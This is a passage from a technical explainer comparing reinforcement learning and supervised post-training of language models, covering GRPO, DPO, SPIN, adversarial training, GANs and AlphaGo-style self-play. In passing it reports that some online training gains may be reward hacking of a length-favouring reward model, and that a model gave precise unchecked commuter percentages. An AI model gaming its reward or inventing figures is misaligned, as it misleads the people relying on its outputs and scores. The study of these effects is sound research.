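In all of these "supervised" versions, the current model writes five answers to each prompt and a checker marks them. Ordinary SFT uses neither the model's own answers nor a checker, and its loss has no term for making a particular answer less probable.

The version with both kinds of answer gives correct ones a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. Averaged over the sampled answers, this is the basic policy-gradient formula with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. For the four answers above, the weights would be 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, compared with 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 in GRPO. The version with only correct answers is the same formula with a baseline of 0. All the runs therefore still used trial and error, and the experiment compares policy gradients that differ in their baselines and scaling. It suggests that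 this choice makes little difference on easy tasks with small models, despite the strong reputation of GRPO's weighting.

The structural assumptions don't remove it either. A list of all the moves so far also determines a chess position, and a program that stored positions that way would still be learning chess. A policy gradient without discounting also spreads credit evenly, since it gives every token the full final reward. Samineni and colleagues are right that this is crude, and that states and transitions add little when a model writes one answer to a fixed prompt. Their first assumption fails once a model uses tools, because the context then contains text that the model did not write. They acknowledge that their result does not rule out other formulations.

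They also attribute the long reasoning that GRPO produces to a side effect of how the algorithm assigns penalties. DeepSeek's version divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.00058, so training favors longer wrong answers. On Countdown, wrong answers grew longer during training, while correct ones stayed about the same length. But this effect comes from the division by length, which other developers have removed, so it is little evidence about whether GRPO is reinforcement learning.

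### The same equations in the other direction

Qin and Springenberg (2025) use much the same mathematics to reach the opposite-sounding conclusion, stated in their title: *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Developers who collect many answers and keep only the good ones are in effect giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Qin and Springenberg show that SFT on the kept answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

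One way to see this uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the answers before anyone sorted them, and $R$ the reward of 1 or 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\,R\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right].$$

On the right-hand side, only the average of $R \log \pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the model, and this average is the SFT objective on the answers kept.

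Suppose there is one good answer, and its probability under $q$ is 0.2. The bound equals the expected reward when the model also gives that answer a probability of 0.2. If the model's probability rises to 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 but the bound is 0.48. SFT on old answers therefore tracks the reinforcement learning objective well near the distribution they were sampled from, and less well further away. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the examples. A model trained with their variant scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, which they describe as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms.

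*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) arrives at a similar limit through a different argument. Without negative examples, a model tends to stay close to the distribution its data came from, so it can improve only so much before it has to generate new answers. But adding negative examples to a fixed dataset is dangerous. As an answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the loss keeps rewarding further reductions and can wreck the model. On-policy training limits this effect because the model rarely samples answers that have become very unlikely. This is one reason to think the baselines of Samineni and colleagues, which pushed down wrong answers, worked because those answers were freshly sampled.

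SFT also looks odd as reinforcement learning at the level of single tokens, because the earlier rewriting of SFT as a policy gradient requires a reward of $1/\pi(y^\star)$ for the right token. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a reward of 1,000. *On the Generalization of SFT* identifies an implicit reward of this kind as a reason why SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to multiply each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels the factor and takes one line of code. The modified method beat standard SFT on several mathematics and programming benchmarks.

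Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that most of these methods have objectives of the same form when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earn 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Each method performs gradient ascent on an increasing function $h(p)$, averaged over the questions. For REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, the function is $p$. For rejection sampling, which means sampling answers and running SFT on the correct ones, it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of $h$ at $p$ determines how much weight the method gives a question.

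| Method | $h(p)$ | Slope at $p = 0.01$ | Slope at $p = 0.5$ | Slope at $p = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling with SFT | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Rejection sampling gives by far the most weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong. GRPO also gives these extra weight, but it gives the same extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would reach the same result with any of the three. Davis and Recht compare the argument over which is best to the old argument over two standard losses for classifiers, and they see no reason to prefer anything to plain $p$.

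They also doubt that $\log p$ has a natural justification when a question has many correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for mathematics by treating the reasoning as hidden and only the final result as the answer. Each question then has one correct label, $p$ is the probability of that label, and maximising $\log p$ is how a supervised classifier is trained.

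The same update can therefore be called supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht remark that reinforcement learning for language models mostly resembles supervised learning, except that the model in training writes its own examples. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta stated the general idea in a 2020 title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. Whether supervised training can replace reinforcement learning then depends on how much it matters that the model writes its own examples.

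### Why answers from the current model help

In theory, the reinforcement learning step adds nothing to RLHF because, as Panchenko argued, sampling against a frozen reward model adds no information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. RLHF and offline DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum each time.

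They then tested the prediction on summaries of online posts, using Pythia models. They kept the starting model, the human comparisons and the loss the same, and changed only where the training summaries came from. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries per post, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Online DPO did clearly better with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO with no new human judgments also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

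A second pass of offline training did not close the gap with online training, so extra training steps were not the cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the explanation that redundant examples make the optimum easier to find.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Swamy and colleagues compare this with a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route from anywhere requires knowing the right direction in every cell. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are best for some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search all policies with the same data. In line with this, reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at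 picking the best of several summaries as reward models the same size as the policy.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Grading by that measure requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement there, although another pass of offline DPO brought a little, so the model could still improve.

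These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. They are not conclusive, since a two-word summary leaves less room for any method to do well, and a reward model that has to infer unseen reference texts may just be a bad reward model. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, and their experiments cover a single task. The result still qualifies the information argument, because sampling can get more out of the preferences already collected even if it adds no new ones.

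### How fresh the answers have to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the choice of loss from the age of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics scored by a checker and on ordinary user requests scored by a reward model. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had written before training. Online DPO and GRPO used new answers at every step. Semi-online DPO updated the model that wrote the answers only every 100 steps for the mathematics result in the table and every 10 steps for the user requests.

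| Training | Math500, correct answers | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 58.9% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On Math500, a set of competition problems, offline DPO achieved a little over half of the improvement that online DPO did. The three methods that trained on more recently generated answers differed by less than one standard error. Updating the model that generated the answers therefore mattered much more than changing the loss from DPO to GRPO, which made almost no difference. The gap between offline and online training was larger on AlpacaEval, and it remained with a different AI judge. Some of the online gain on AlpacaEval may be reward hacking, since the reward model favoured long answers, although the benchmark corrects for length. All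 the runs started from the same model.

The offline answers in this comparison were out of date, but they came from the model being trained. Answers from a different model seem to help even less. In *CroCo* (2026), an experiment on tuning models across languages, DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B, never improved it by more than 1.7 points and often had no effect or made it slightly worse. Poor answers probably don't explain this result, because training on aya-3B's answers improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings.

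A classification loss can therefore replace the policy gradient on the tasks where researchers have compared them, as long as the model keeps generating new answers for training. With 100 steps between updates, semi-online DPO is a series of short supervised runs, each preceded by a round of sampling and scoring. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online versions of DPO between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning, because the learner supplies the answers but the signal is still a preference. In the mathematics runs, that preference differed little from a reward, since the preferred answer in each pair was the one the checker had given a reward of 1, and the other had received 0.

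## Adversarial training with a changing judge

In most of the training runs described so far, the judge, whether a reward model or a checker, stays the same while the language model learns. Adversarial training adds something that adapts to the model's current weaknesses. It can work with or without reinforcement learning, depending on whether the model learns from the right output, a direction in which to change its output, or only a score.

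### Worst-case inputs

Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such changes as a single problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

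Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes small enough to be allowed. The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image.

Suppose a classifier computes a score of $2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixel values and takes a positive score to mean "cat". A picture of a cat with pixels 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.8, and the loss is 0.37. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2. To raise the loss the most, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives a lower first pixel and a higher second one. The pixels become 0.3 and 0.4, the score falls to 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.60. The classifier then takes an ordinary training step on the changed picture, still labeled "cat".

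For a real network, the attacker repeats such steps, returning to the permitted range after each one. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and always ended at similar losses, so changes that raise the loss much further are probably hard to find with gradients. Their best network for handwritten digits was over 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs was 46% accurate.

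This training uses no reward. The correct label is given throughout, so the classifier doesn't have to try out answers and see how they score. The same holds for SFT on written refusals to worst-case prompts. Words can't be shifted by a small amount such as 0.2, so the search for these prompts has to try different wordings or alter the vectors that represent the words inside the model, but the target answer stays fixed. If the attacker is a second language model that earns a reward for each successful prompt, only the attacker learns by reinforcement learning. The defender would too if it sampled its own replies and trained on their scores.

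### Generators and discriminators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the opponent judges outputs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The objective is

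$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

For a fixed generator, a given image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x) \log(1 - D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible discriminator,

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}.$$

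If an image makes up 3% of the real data and 1% of the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.75. If the generator overproduces the image, at 6% of its output, the score drops to 0.33. When the two distributions are equal, every image scores 0.5, so the generator can't raise its score by changing which images it produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, they alternated single training steps for the two networks. They also had the generator maximise $\log D$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D)$, because the discriminator easily rejects the generator's images early in training, when $\log D$ gives a stronger gradient. At $D = 0.01$, the slope of $\log D$ is 100, while the slope of $\log(1-D)$ is about $-1$. With this change,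 the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the zero-sum version is interesting mainly because it is easy to analyse.

An image GAN is adversarial, but its generator is not trained by reinforcement learning. The discriminator is a differentiable function of the pixels, so backpropagation can compute how a slight change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's score, and use this to update the generator's parameters. A reward would provide only the score, such as 0.3, without indicating what to change.

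### The discriminator as a reward for text

The discriminator's gradient can't pass directly to a text generator through its output, because tokens are discrete. A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51, but no token is a slightly altered "cat". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the generator as a policy whose reward is $D(y)$, the discriminator's estimate that the finished text $y$ is real. The policy gradient needs only the value of this reward, just as it does when the reward comes from a human rating or a software test. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) lists the method under "Adversarial Reinforcement Learning".

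The discriminator scored only finished texts, so Yu and colleagues divided the credit among the tokens by completing each partial text several times and averaging the scores. Suppose a line of a poem could continue with "moon" or "invoice". If two completions after "moon" score 0.6 and 0.8, and two after "invoice" score 0.1 and 0.3, the value of "moon" is 0.7 and the value of "invoice" is 0.2.

The policy-gradient formula assumes a fixed scoring rule, but here the rule changes whenever the discriminator trains on newly generated text, so each update is correct only for the current discriminator. Yu and colleagues found that when they trained the generator for many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly and then received increasingly misleading scores. Training was stable when they updated the discriminator before the generator had learned to fool it. The failure under infrequent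 updates resembles over-optimisation of a fixed reward model, except that retraining the discriminator needs no human labels.

One test of SeqGAN used artificial sequences from a randomly initialised network, so the probability of each generated text under that network could be calculated. Scores were based on this probability, with lower scores meaning more probable text. SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for ordinary next-token training. Policy-gradient training with a fixed reward, based on overlap with reference texts, scored 8.95, so most of the gain came from the changing judge. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human work, compared with 42% of poems from next-token training and 60% of real poems.

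These tests measure whether individual texts look right but barely measure variety. A generator that always wrote the network's most probable sequence would get the best possible score on the artificial data. This matters because GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing a few outputs that pass.

### Adversarial imitation

The same idea works for robots. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to copy an expert from recorded behaviour alone. Supervised copying tends to fail with little data because errors build up. A driver who drifts slightly towards the kerb soon reaches positions missing from the recordings, and steers worse there. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour and then training on it. But it is slow, because many versions run reinforcement learning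 in full for every reward function they try.

Given a situation and the action taken in it, Ho and Ermon's discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the learner. The learner's reward is $-\log D$, so a pair that looks like the expert's, with $D = 0.1$, gets a reward of 2.3, and an obvious imitation, with $D = 0.9$, gets 0.1. Training alternates between one discriminator step and one policy step, and each policy step can change the policy only by a limited amount.

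On nine simulated control tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. For a humanoid learning to walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while supervised copying never exceeded 60%. Supervised copying needed less data on one simple reaching task. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

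This is reinforcement learning by the usual definitions. The learner tries actions in an environment whose workings it does not know, and its actions affect what it faces next. Yet its only aim is to imitate, and it learns to do so from experience. Sutton's contrast between mimicking people and learning from experience therefore does not divide training methods neatly.

### Refreshed reward models and discriminators

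RLHF can also have a changing judge. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons of the current model's texts and retraining the reward model on them. This closely resembles training a discriminator on fresh samples, but a reward model learns to predict which texts people prefer, while a discriminator learns to tell generated texts from real ones.

| Judge | Training data | Updates | What ends training |
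| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward model | People's comparisons of answers | None while the policy trains | Developers stop it, ideally before over-optimisation |
| Refreshed reward model | The same, plus comparisons of the policy's newer answers | Whenever new human labels arrive | Developers stop it, or people no longer prefer the newer answers |
| Discriminator | Reference texts and the learner's own texts | Every few steps, without new labels | In theory, a score of 0.5 for everything |

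A reward model that is updated during training learns to match human preferences. If the policy finds nonsense that scores highly, new human comparisons can correct the score, so the process resembles adversarial training. But the reward model is not penalized for giving an excellent answer a high score, whereas a discriminator is penalized for classifying generated text as real, because its objective is directly opposed to the generator's.

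After training, a good reward model still ranks answers, so developers can use it to train another policy. A discriminator at equilibrium gives every output the same score, so it would give no signal for training a new policy. The generator's average reward is also a poor measure of progress, because it may fall either because the text got worse or because the discriminator got better.

### SPIN step by step

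Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, removed both the separate discriminator and the policy gradient. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has been through SFT and reuses the same example answers:

1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the dataset.
2. A new copy, $\pi_\theta$, trains to prefer the dataset's answer $y$ to $y'$.
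3. The new copy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and writes the next round's answers.

The loss has the same form as DPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

The log-ratios serve as the discriminator. Chen and colleagues call this self-play because the model competes with its earlier version, but the competition has no outcome other than the value of the loss function.

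Training stops changing the model when the model's distribution equals the dataset's. At that point $y$ and $y'$ are drawn from the same distribution, so any change to the model gives them the same average log-ratio. The difference inside the loss is therefore zero on average. Because the loss is convex, spreading the differences around zero can only raise it, so no change to the model improves the loss.

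A resting point is not a guarantee that training gets there. Chen and colleagues show that if each round finds the exact optimum of its loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If a dataset contains two answers to a prompt equally often and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9, one round of training with $\lambda = 1$ changes that probability to 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$ it falls to 0.75, then 0.63, then 0.57. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it drops to 0.1, returns to 0.9 in the next round, and keeps alternating forever. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, which dampens such swings, but the example fits Chen and colleagues' advice to raise $\lambda$ as the model approaches the data.

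SPIN, run with 50,000 prompts, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while more SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the remaining two 1.0 combined. Longer training in the first round never matched the second round's results, which agrees with the evidence that fresh answers matter more than the choice of loss.

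One of their examples is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's reference answer suggests buses and includes a disclaimer about lacking current data. The starting model gave a figure of 55% for commuters who drive and precise figures for the alternatives. After one round of training, it no longer gave percentages. This is an improvement, but it came from training the model to resemble the reference answer, since nobody had checked the figures.

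SPIN also lowers the probability of good text in the model's answer. If the dataset has "Anna will bring cake on Friday" and the model writes "Anna will bring wine on Friday", the shared opening cancels out of the loss, but "on Friday" does not because it follows different text in each answer. *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, 2026) masks the words that the two answers share in the same order and trains on the rest. It reports improvements of up to 16% on a benchmark for summarising dialogues.

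### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN and Ho and Ermon's method in one family. A reward player looks for a function $r$ that scores the reference answers above the model's, and a policy player tries to close the gap:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \psi(r).$$

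The term $\psi(r)$ restricts the reward function, and different restrictions lead to different measures of the distance between the two distributions. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, then gives SPIN. SPIN is related to adversarial imitation as DPO is to RLHF. Li and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, because they see no meaningful transitions in writing text.

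Their analysis also shows that nothing limits the size of SPIN's implicit rewards, and that its loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two answers widens. In their runs, the gradient started at around 10,000 and then collapsed to around 0.0001. To fix this, they propose a squared loss that pulls the reward towards a fixed positive value for reference answers and a fixed negative value for the model's own. With this loss, the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100.

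The new method's gains were uneven. After three rounds of it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.9 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, compared with 69.7 for plain SFT and 68.3 for SPIN. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the method improved on the untrained model by 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. SPIN had no consistent advantage over SFT in these experiments, which weakens Chen and colleagues' case for it.

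Li and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches equilibrium, but developers use the last policy. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 matches the data perfectly on average but is wrong in every round.

### One model as writer and judge

*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) returns to the original GAN objective, using one modern language model as both generator and discriminator. The system, SGALM, takes four examples from a dataset and generates a new one, including the question. The same model then labels real and generated examples "Real" or "Fake". The discriminator's score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of "Real" and "Fake".

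The model learns to discriminate through ordinary classification. It learns to generate with a policy gradient, because its examples are sampled text and the score is a number. A single training run therefore alternates between supervised and reinforcement learning on the same parameters.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with margins of error between about one and two points:

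| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MBPP (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| SFT | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| SPIN | 69.3 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| SGALM, generation updates only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
| SGALM | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

Training the judge as well as the writer added 2.1 points in mathematics, 1.6 in programming and 0.4 in science. Only the mathematics gain is clearly larger than the margin of error.

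GANs need the generator and discriminator to stay roughly matched, and here they did not. Before training, the model gave both real and generated examples scores of about 0.99. After one round, real examples still scored above 0.9 on average, but generated ones scored below 0.2. Real examples from the test set scored like those from the training set, so the model had not simply memorised the training examples. Developers of image GANs can weaken a discriminator that is too strong, but this is harder when it shares its parameters with the generator. Wu, Wang and Yao instead rescaled the scores within each batch, so that the generator learned from how generated examples compared with one another.

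They saw no mode collapse, though their evidence is mixed. The trained model began 28% of its mathematics problems with a bakery, and the untrained model had a similar tendency. The problems diverged after the opening, and only 1.25% were about a bakery that makes cupcakes. However, shared openings are a crude test, since problems with different wording can still have the same structure.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual remedies for instability, such as extra discriminator steps and altered losses, as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly. According to the survey, training with finite models and samples can still cycle or collapse.

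### The ceiling set by the reference data

All of these methods train the model to match a fixed set of examples, which limits them even when training goes well. Suppose 70% of the reference solutions to a problem are correct, and the model has reached 90%. The best discriminator based only on correctness gives correct solutions a score of $0.7/(0.7+0.9) \approx 0.44$ and wrong ones $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$. The model gets a higher reward for wrong solutions because they are rarer in its output than in the reference set. A checker would still reward the correct solutions.

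Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits what SPIN can achieve, and they suggest changing the target during training to get past that limit. They describe the target answers as human in their theory, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues in the dataset, so the limit in their experiments was not set by human answers.

A model below the ceiling still has room to improve, and a few thousand examples only roughly represent the distribution they come from. This may be why SGALM's generated examples were useful as training data. A smaller model scored 57.2% on GSM8K after SFT on the 7,470 real examples, and 59.7% when the developers added four times as many generated ones, filtered by SGALM's own scores. Unfiltered examples from an untrained model lowered the score to 54.3%.

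### A critic with an outside check

The ceiling disappears if the opponent has to point out a real fault instead of a difference from the reference. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), for tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. For example, a generator writes a biography, a critic names one claim in it that is likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks that claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

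An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test. Write $R(x,y,c)$ for the validator's verdict of 1 or 0 on test $c$. The objective for the generator $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ is then

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi_c} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big].$$

This has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' problem, with a worst-case test instead of a worst-case image. But both players write text and receive only a verdict on it, so both learn by trial and error. The updates use the DPO loss on pairs of successful and unsuccessful samples, although the researchers say that PPO or GRPO would also work.

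How much the generator learns depends on the critic's skill. If one of the ten facts in a biography is wrong, a critic that picks a fact at random misses it nine times in ten, and the generator is rewarded despite the error. But if the critic is perfect and every sampled biography contains an error, all the rewards are 0 and there are no pairs to train on.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writing eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000 for the critic. Training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the validator also measured the final accuracy.

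In programming, the critic proposes test cases. The system averaged 56.6 over several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.1 for the starting model. The margins are small, but the system used 192,000 test runs during training, while training on the fixed set used 7.86 million.

The researchers also froze the critic to test whether it needs to keep learning. When a smaller model wrote biographies, a slightly higher share of its facts were correct with the frozen critic (82.5%) than with the learning critic (81.7%), because it wrote less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, the generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the problems and the one trained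 with the learning critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

The validator matters more than either version of the critic. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the starting model's 61.9%.

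## Self-play games between language models

AlphaGo, whose self-play critics of RLHF often cite as the example of real reinforcement learning, began by imitating people. Its successors learned with a loss much like the one used in supervised fine-tuning.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the next move in games between human experts, which *Planning in LLMs* compares to predicting the next token of a text. The developers then fine-tuned a copy of the network with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, on games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without looking ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move.

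This network played out games against itself from 30 million different positions, and a separate value network learned from the results, by ordinary supervised training, to predict the winner from a position. The self-play network did not choose moves in the finished program. During a match, AlphaGo combined the value network with a tree search, which follows promising moves through possible continuations and rates each move by where it leads. The network trained to imitate people suggested which moves to explore, because it did this better than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The developers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

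AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It had one network with two outputs, a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. At every turn of a game against itself, it ran a search that started from the network's suggestions and ended with its own distribution over moves, $\hat\pi(a)$. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss was

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a)\,\log p(a),$$

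where $z$ is the final result, 1 or −1. The second term is the SFT loss with the search's choices in place of a human example. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 and the search settles on it 60% of the time, training pulls the 0.1 towards 0.6. Looking ahead makes even a weak network play better, so the search supplies better moves than the network would have chosen. Copying them strengthens the network, which in turn strengthens the next search.

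AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It always played with its latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used the best one so far. Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that by 2020 the open-source program KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40.

AlphaGo Zero's loss contains no policy gradient, but the system is still reinforcement learning in the textbook's sense, because it generates its own games and learns from their results. Its optimiser is closer to supervised fine-tuning than RLHF's is, so the argument that RLHF isn't true reinforcement learning can't rest on AlphaGo's optimiser.

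### Why an improving opponent is a curriculum

A policy gradient learns from differences between rewards. If a player wins with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or −1, the variance of the reward is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.04 at $p = 0.01$. A beginner who plays a champion loses almost every game, so neither learns much about which moves were better. A player and its copy are always about equally strong, so wins and losses stay roughly balanced from the first random games to expert play.

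The fixed rule for winning matters as much as the opponent. A trick that beats the copy is a real win under that rule, and training then rewards the copy for learning to counter it. The reward model in Karpathy's thought experiment, by contrast, could give a high score to a position that only looks won.

This kind of curriculum stops improving a program once it plays the game perfectly. In the stones game, a program that has learned to take two from a pile of five wins every time it moves first, and no copy of itself can make winning harder. A program has enormous room to improve beyond human experts at Go, but almost none at noughts and crosses.

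### What self-play guarantees

The strongest theoretical argument for self-play applies to two-player zero-sum games. Let $u(\pi, \pi')$ be the first player's expected payoff when the players use policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for games with finitely many options and players who may randomise,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} u(\pi,\pi') = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\pi').$$

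The number on both sides is the value of the game. The policies that achieve it form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the game treats both players alike, its value is zero. In that case, a policy in equilibrium with a copy of itself cannot lose on average to any opponent, including those it never faced in training.

As with SPIN, training may not reach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its previous version plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the learner never gets better overall. The equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which is the learner's average play over a full cycle. Training against a range of earlier versions, as AlphaGo's developers did, makes such cycles less likely.

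The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. For example, two copies of a driving program may learn to keep left. Neither copy gains by switching sides alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the program will crash in a country where people drive on the right. Games with three or more players have similar problems, because a policy that is safe against one group of opponents can do badly against another.

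### When the rules decide who wins

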